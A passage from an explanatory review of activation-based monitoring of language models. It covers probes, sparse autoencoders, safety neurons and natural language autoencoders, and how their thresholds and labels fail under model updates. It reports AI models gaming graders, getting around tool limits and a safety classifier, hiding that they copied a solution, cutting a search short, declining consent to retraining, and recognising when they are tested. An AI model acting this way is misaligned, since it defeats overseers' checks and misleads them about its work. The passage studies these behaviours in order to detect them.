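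Setting a threshold with any confidence also requires a minimum number of harmless examples. Suppose we put the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. The probability of drawing a sample that puts it so low that more than 5% of all harmless cases score above it is at most 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5% at m = 59. Keeping the false positive rate to 1% with the same confidence requires 299 cases. One of Gao's datasets had only 23 independent harmless cases, so Gao set no threshold and did not report the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

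Even with enough examples, the threshold may not carry over to new data. In the agent test, the main probe's threshold was set for a 10% false positive rate, but the actual rate was 18.7%. Gao attributes this to a difference between the cases used to set the threshold and those used to test it.

### When the model changes

Companies keep updating their models, but a probe is fitted to one version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new activations. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, but in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning. Smaller changes in how a model runs matter even less. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing the number of inputs processed together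 or the numerical precision never moved a probe's accuracy by more than 0.47 percentage points.

The damage also depended on the concept. Across all updates, probes for private information lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests the model should refuse. Duan recovered most of the lost AUROC by retraining the probes on the updated models. The models still represented the concepts, but in somewhat different directions. This is a milder form of the rotation that McCann found between separately trained models.

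Duan repaired the old probes without new labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a map between their activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. But Duan judged the repairs by AUROC, which doesn't show whether the old threshold still gives the intended false positive rate.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the false positive rate directly. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts score above the old threshold. Shire and Kim set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate and ran 18 tests with pairs of published models. The rate at least doubled in ten of them. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. None of the 18 probes met Duan's criteria for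 being out of date.

Most of the large increases came from turning a base model into a chat model, which is a bigger change than a deployed model usually undergoes. The most dangerous change, though, came between two releases of the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5% while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. False alarms also fell, so an operator who counted them might have thought the monitor had improved.

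A simple repair is to keep a set of harmless prompts, score them with the updated model, and choose a new threshold. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine tests where Shire and Kim report it. The repair doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. In one test, that rate was 40% before the update and 35% after the repair. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones while keeping the same threshold was less reliable. The false positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 of them with another.

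### How many examples a concept needs

Real examples of the monitored behaviour are often scarce, so developers usually have a language model write examples instead. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared probes for three concepts on an open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. For the first two, a typical probe made half of its total improvement with 22 examples, and 80 examples were almost as good as 590. Probes for instruction-following needed 164 examples to make half of their improvement, and cutting their training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by up to 0.21.

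This was because the concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind of example worked on other kinds. Checkervarty divided each concept into kinds, such as refusing without a good reason or contradicting a source the user had supplied. For a typical kind, 7 to 11 examples of it were enough for half of the improvement, whatever the concept, so the individual kinds of instruction failure were not hard to learn. When a probe was trained on one kind and tested on the others, its AUROC on generated examples was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for following instructions. On real examples, the figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.

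Developers can use this to estimate how much data they need. If a concept has K kinds and the AUROC on other kinds is T, the full set should need about 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) times as many examples as one kind does. This factor rises from 1 when T is 1, where one kind covers everything, to K when T is 0.5, where the kinds have nothing in common. For following instructions, with six kinds and T = 0.80, the formula gives 3, but the measured factor was about 5. The estimate is therefore rough, and it is based on only three concepts.

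The same test would be useful for deception. If lying about the result of a calculation and hiding a plan produce different activations, a probe trained on lies about calculations could miss hidden plans, and adding more examples of those lies would not help much.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Even a probe that passes all of these tests shows only that a concept can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to detect errors in a model's input, points out that inputs with and without an error also differ in details such as digits, units and length. A probe can detect these details instead of the error.

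Gao makes a related argument about hidden intentions. A model's activations are a fixed function of the text it has read, so they can't contain any information about its future behaviour that isn't implicit in the text and the model's weights. An ideal observer with the full text could predict the behaviour at least as well as any probe. In practice, extracting that information from the text may take a lot of computation, so a probe that needs little is useful. But the probe's success doesn't prove that it has found a secret plan. The argument assumes that the observer sees everything the model saw.

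Claims about what a model "knows" therefore need care. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes probes for reward hacking (getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve). It reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. The signal is enough for a detector, but it doesn't establish the title's claim that models know, because a signal can accompany a behaviour without being knowledge that the model acts on.

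A probe also finds only what its labels describe. One trained to detect cyberattacks may not detect fraud, and it may miss kinds of attack that its examples leave out. A language model can judge a conversation more flexibly. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude, after each response, whether the conversation was potentially harmful and what kind of harm it involved. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, with a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. Self-assessment has also revealed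 large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

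## Monitoring many concepts at once

To catch problems that no probe was trained to detect, an operator could monitor a large set of units, such as all of a model's neurons or all the features in a dictionary, and investigate any that become unusually active.

### The cost of reading every unit

Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. It uses almost every weight once per token, so processing a token takes about 8 billion multiplications. The model already computes its 458,752 neuron activations, so comparing each one with a threshold adds less than 0.01% to the number of operations.

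An SAE adds more work because its encoder needs 4,096 multiplications for each feature. With 131,072 features, that is about 0.54 billion multiplications per token, or about 7% of the number the model itself performs. Running an encoder of this size at all 32 layers takes about 17 billion multiplications per token, roughly twice as many as the model performs.

An operator who needs only some of the features can avoid much of this computation. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, each feature's value can be computed without the other features' weights, so reading 1,000 chosen features takes about 4 million multiplications, or 0.05% of the number the model itself performs. A TopK encoder has to compute every feature to find the largest ones. With any encoder, an operator who reads only chosen features can't notice one that nobody thought to choose.

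Including rare concepts in the full inventory requires far more computation. Under the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, covering concepts that occur once per billion tokens takes about a billion live features. The encoder for a single layer would then need about 4 trillion multiplications per token, 500 times as many as the model itself.

An operator may also want to search old conversations for a new concept. Storing every neuron activation at two bytes takes about 0.9 megabytes per token, or 9 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Dictionary features take much less space because most are zero. With 50 active features per layer and six bytes for each, the same conversation needs about 100 megabytes. The operator could save as much space by keeping only the 50 largest neuron activations in each layer for each token, or could store just the text and run the model again.

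### Labels, gaps and updates

| | Neurons | Dictionary with 131,072 features per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Units in all 32 layers | 458,752 | 4.2 million |
| Extra computing | Almost none | 7% for one layer, about 215% for all |
| Cost of labels | $21,000 | $3,000 for one layer, $96,000 for all |
| Rare concepts | May have no neuron of their own | Often have no feature |
| Missed variance | None of the MLP layer's output | Up to 35% in Claude 3 Sonnet |
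| After fine-tuning | Labels and thresholds need checking | The same, and the dictionary may fit less well |

The labelling costs are based on the 2.3 cents per description that Choi and colleagues paid for Llama 3.1 8B. At that price, wrong labels are a bigger concern than cost, because a reviewer who trusts one may dismiss a real problem.

Together, the neurons account for all of the layer's output, but a separate alarm on each one can still miss a concept spread over several, such as "social security" in the Pythia models. An operator who uses a dictionary could flag tokens with an unusually large reconstruction error, but the error does not identify what the dictionary missed.

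Fine-tuning leaves each neuron in its place, although its role may change. A dictionary can also remain usable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes an SAE trained on one snapshot from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The SAE's reconstruction error and number of active features stayed stable on other snapshots. As with probes, this doesn't show that old thresholds still give the same number of false alarms. For a model trained from scratch, the operator would have to label the neurons again, and train and label a new dictionary.

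### How false alarms add up

Suppose an operator watches 1,000 units and sets each threshold so that 0.01% of harmless conversations exceed it. If the units are independent, the share of harmless conversations that set off at least one alarm is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. For every million harmless conversations, the operator would have to review about 95,000, which would take almost 1,600 hours at one minute each. With the same false-alarm rate for each of the 458,752 neurons, an average harmless conversation would set off 46 alarms.

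Real units are not independent. If eleven features all respond to San Francisco, one conversation about the city may set off all eleven, so fewer conversations raise an alarm than calculated. Whether or not the units are independent, 1,000 units that each flag 0.01% of conversations can flag at most 10% in total.

The operator could bring the total down to 1% by lowering each unit's rate to 0.001%. But confirming that rate for even one unit with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 harmless conversations, and the stricter thresholds would miss more of the real cases.

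The real cases may be very rare. Anthropic reported that fewer than 0.01% of the Claude Mythos 5.1 outputs it monitored contained certain unwanted actions aimed at completing the user's task. If one conversation in 10,000 contained such an action and the 1,000 units caught all of them, only about one flagged conversation in 950 would be a real case. An operator therefore needs either a shorter list of units or an efficient way to sort the alarms.

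### Safety neurons and the refusal direction

One way to shorten the list is to keep only the neurons that contribute to a particular behaviour. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, did this for refusals in six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "bomb" and "model", so that only one prompt in each pair is harmful. For each layer, they averaged the residual stream over responses to the harmful prompts and over responses to the harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the refusal direction, d.

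When neuron j has the activation aⱼ, it adds aⱼvⱼ to the residual stream, where vⱼ is its list of output weights. Its contribution to refusal is therefore

cⱼ = average of aⱼ(vⱼ·d) over responses to harmful prompts

Chu and colleagues call the neurons with the highest values safety neurons. To test the effect of these neurons, they multiplied the output weights of the top 1% by 1.5 and attacked the models with harmful prompts that ended in a string of characters designed to prevent a refusal. On average across the six models, the share of responses that a classifier judged safe rose from 42% to 72%. The improvement ranged from 15 percentage points in Llama 2 to 61 in Qwen 2.5.

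In this case, neurons and directions are compatible accounts of where the model carries a concept. The residual stream is a sum, so its score on the refusal direction is the total contribution of all earlier neurons and attention heads. If 1,000 neurons each contribute 0.01, the total is 10, but no single neuron stands out. Reading the direction is the better way to detect a refusal, though the neurons help show where the refusal comes from. Even the top 1% of neurons in Llama 3 8B is about 4,600, too many to give each its own alarm.

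A refusal monitor also detects misuse poorly. When an attack succeeds, the model does not refuse, so the refusal score may be low in the cases the operator most needs to catch. The operator could add a probe for harmful requests and look for conversations where the probe's score is high but the refusal score is low.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, report that safety behaviour can depend on fewer than 0.3% of a model's units. If so, basing both a safeguard and its monitor on those units would be risky, because one small change to the model could disable both. Ordinary updates might cause such a change. Chu and colleagues did not test whether their safety neurons keep their role after further fine-tuning.

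### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Another way to shorten the list is to look only at features whose activity has changed. Anthropic did this in 2025 to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said during safety tests that the situation looked like a test, and models rarely do anything harmful after saying this. The tests could therefore make the model look safer than it is, even when it recognised a test without saying so.

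The researchers ran the same SAE on an early snapshot and on the final model, then ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased on each set of test scenarios. They didn't have to choose a concept in advance, and a language model wrote most of the feature labels. On the tests for harmful behaviour, the ten features that increased most included several for fake or fictional content. In one set, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. The same top ten included features for word fragments and for the colons in a data format, so a person still had to judge which changes mattered.

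The researchers then tested whether these features affected behaviour. They chose ten SAE features related to fiction, fakery or tests, and four directions fitted to pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and steered the model away from each one separately. Without steering, in 100 scenarios where the model could do something harmful, it remarked on the test more than 80% of the time and never took the harmful action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also led to harmful actions, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, took harmful actions in about 11% of scenarios without any steering.

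As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced the remarks less and produced no harmful actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. The effect depended on the scenario. Suppression led to harmful actions in only one or a few of 50 cases in a test about sabotaging research, and in none in a test about financial crimes. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some of the directions carried information about ethics as well as about being tested.

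The features were much less useful for predicting what the model would do without steering. The researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot that sometimes took harmful actions. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four main features distinguished harmful from harmless ones only slightly better than chance. Suppressing a feature can therefore change behaviour even when the feature is a poor detector of that behaviour.

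The comparison of snapshots found no features for deception or secrecy. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic warned that the result does not rule out strategic deception. The method can reveal a change only if the dictionary has a feature for it and the feature's average activity shifts enough to rank highly.

### Screening training transcripts

By early 2026, Anthropic was routinely using SAE features in safety tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among the practical methods for investigating the model's behaviour. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published that April, describes the first large-scale use of features to monitor a model during training.

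The researchers started with a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness and distress. For each concept, an automated system built pairs of examples, one with the concept and one without, and used them to find matching SAE features. The researchers also added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts of the model's work on tasks. The search was therefore broad, but it covered only selected concepts rather than every feature in the SAE's dictionary.

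At intervals during post-training, the researchers sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if any feature's value was in the top 1% of a reference set. With 50 independent features, this rule would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts, so the later steps had to remove most of the false alarms. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers discarded groups in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. They filtered the rest for worrying behaviour and read the most concerning groups themselves.

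The system card describes three of the episodes they found:

- A feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the computer for files that showed how its task would be graded. It eventually found the grading criteria.
- Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active during a task in a web browser. The model had decided that it couldn't finish with the tools it had, so it opened another program to run commands directly.
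- A feature for guilt and shame was active when the model had to delete files but had no deletion tool, and decided to empty the files instead. The tool was missing because of a bug in the training task.

The third case was useful even though the model's solution was valid, because rewarding the model for getting around an apparent restriction might teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. Reviewers could not have known from the label "guilt" to look for a missing tool, so they had to read the transcript to find the problem. All three cases are selected examples, and they don't show how many similar episodes the system missed.

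Anthropic sometimes corrected problems found in this way, but never used the features' activity directly as a training signal. If it had penalised the model whenever a feature was active, the model might have learned to behave the same way without activating the feature, and the monitor would no longer have detected the behaviour.

A feature's activity also isn't enough to show what the model is trying to do. In one case, a safety classifier stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the classifier, then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan. But another method, which translates activations into words, suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features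 tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

### Describing an activation in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how to translate activations into text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) reads a whole activation vector, so nobody has to decide whether the right unit is a neuron or a direction. It consists of two modified copies of the language model. The verbaliser receives an activation h from one layer and writes a short text, z. The reconstructor predicts h from z alone. The researchers train both to minimise the average of |h − R(z)|², where R(z) is the reconstructor's prediction.

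The reconstructor can learn by ordinary training, because the correct answer is known. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions. Without preparation, it writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text the model had read when it produced each activation. At this point, the reconstructions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Further training raises this to 60% to 80%, so an NLA, like an SAE, leaves out a substantial part of the activation.

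Training rewards accurate reconstructions whether or not the text is true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that hides the real information in word choice or punctuation. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

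False statements were a bigger problem. The texts often described things that were not in the input, and further training did not make this less common. The researchers found three patterns that help a reader judge a statement:

- Statements about general themes were more often true than specific ones. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular source that the text did not mention.
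- Statements that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true statement made the reconstruction worse, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test individual statements.

These checks cover only an NLA's claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the original, so they don't show how often its claims about the model's reasoning are wrong. To check those, the researchers looked for independent evidence. In one test, a calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanation suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate SAE analysis supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the question.

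NLAs can also point to a cause that nobody had thought to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to that language long before the model switched to it, and suggested that the model had inferred the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers then suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. No label for this problem existed beforehand. Once the researchers had found these examples, their conclusion no longer depended on the NLA.

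### Measuring awareness the model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that the model did not state. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a language model judge whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

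With 50 descriptions per transcript, a judge that wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions at random would flag at least one in 78% of ordinary transcripts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website, so false alarms on ordinary text must be much rarer than in this example. The method found signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, and in 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark. The rate fell when the researchers made test scenarios more realistic, as it should if the method measures awareness. But nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the percentages remain uncertain.

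In another experiment, an automated investigator had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it had an NLA but no access to the training data that had caused the problem. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computing required. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens (words or word pieces) for each activation it describes, and its verbaliser is as large as the model itself, so describing every token would take hundreds of times as much computing as running the model. Describing 50 tokens from a 10,000-token transcript, at 300 tokens each, means generating 15,000 tokens, more than the transcript contains. Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

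### Probes first, descriptions second

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a system that avoids most of this overhead. The researchers trained probes, rather than choosing SAE features, for concepts such as dishonesty, reward hacking, evaluation awareness and various emotions. They ran the probes on every transcript for most of post-training. Claude grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and an automated investigator used an NLA to examine the worrying ones. The researchers reviewed the most serious cases themselves and, as before, did not train the model on the probes' scores.

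A boredom probe flagged one of the cases. The model was working on a coding task, and the project's history contained the finished solution. The task didn't forbid looking at it, but the model used it without saying so in its final report. The NLA's descriptions referred to making the work look like good engineering practice. Nobody had designed the boredom probe to find reward hacking, so the case shows that a broad set of probes can catch a problem through a probe meant for something else. A reviewer who searched only the reward-hacking probe's alarms might have missed it.

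Another probe, for instruction violations, flagged a transcript in which the user had asked for an exhaustive search. The model made one search, reported that there were no relevant papers and stopped. The NLA's output suggested that the model was running out of tokens, although a counter in its input showed that 2.43 million remained. Researchers can test this explanation, which they could not have obtained from the probe's score alone.

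Some descriptions are harder to interpret. In a simulated conversation about retraining, the model declined to consent but wrote that it would not sabotage the process. On the same tokens, the NLA produced phrases about weighing sabotage and about the company as an adversary. Anthropic cautioned against taking these phrases as the model's real attitude, because the conversation was already about its autonomy and its objections to retraining. An NLA might describe such themes even if the model had not adopted them. The model also showed no serious resistance or sabotage in this conversation or in Anthropic's other behavioural tests.
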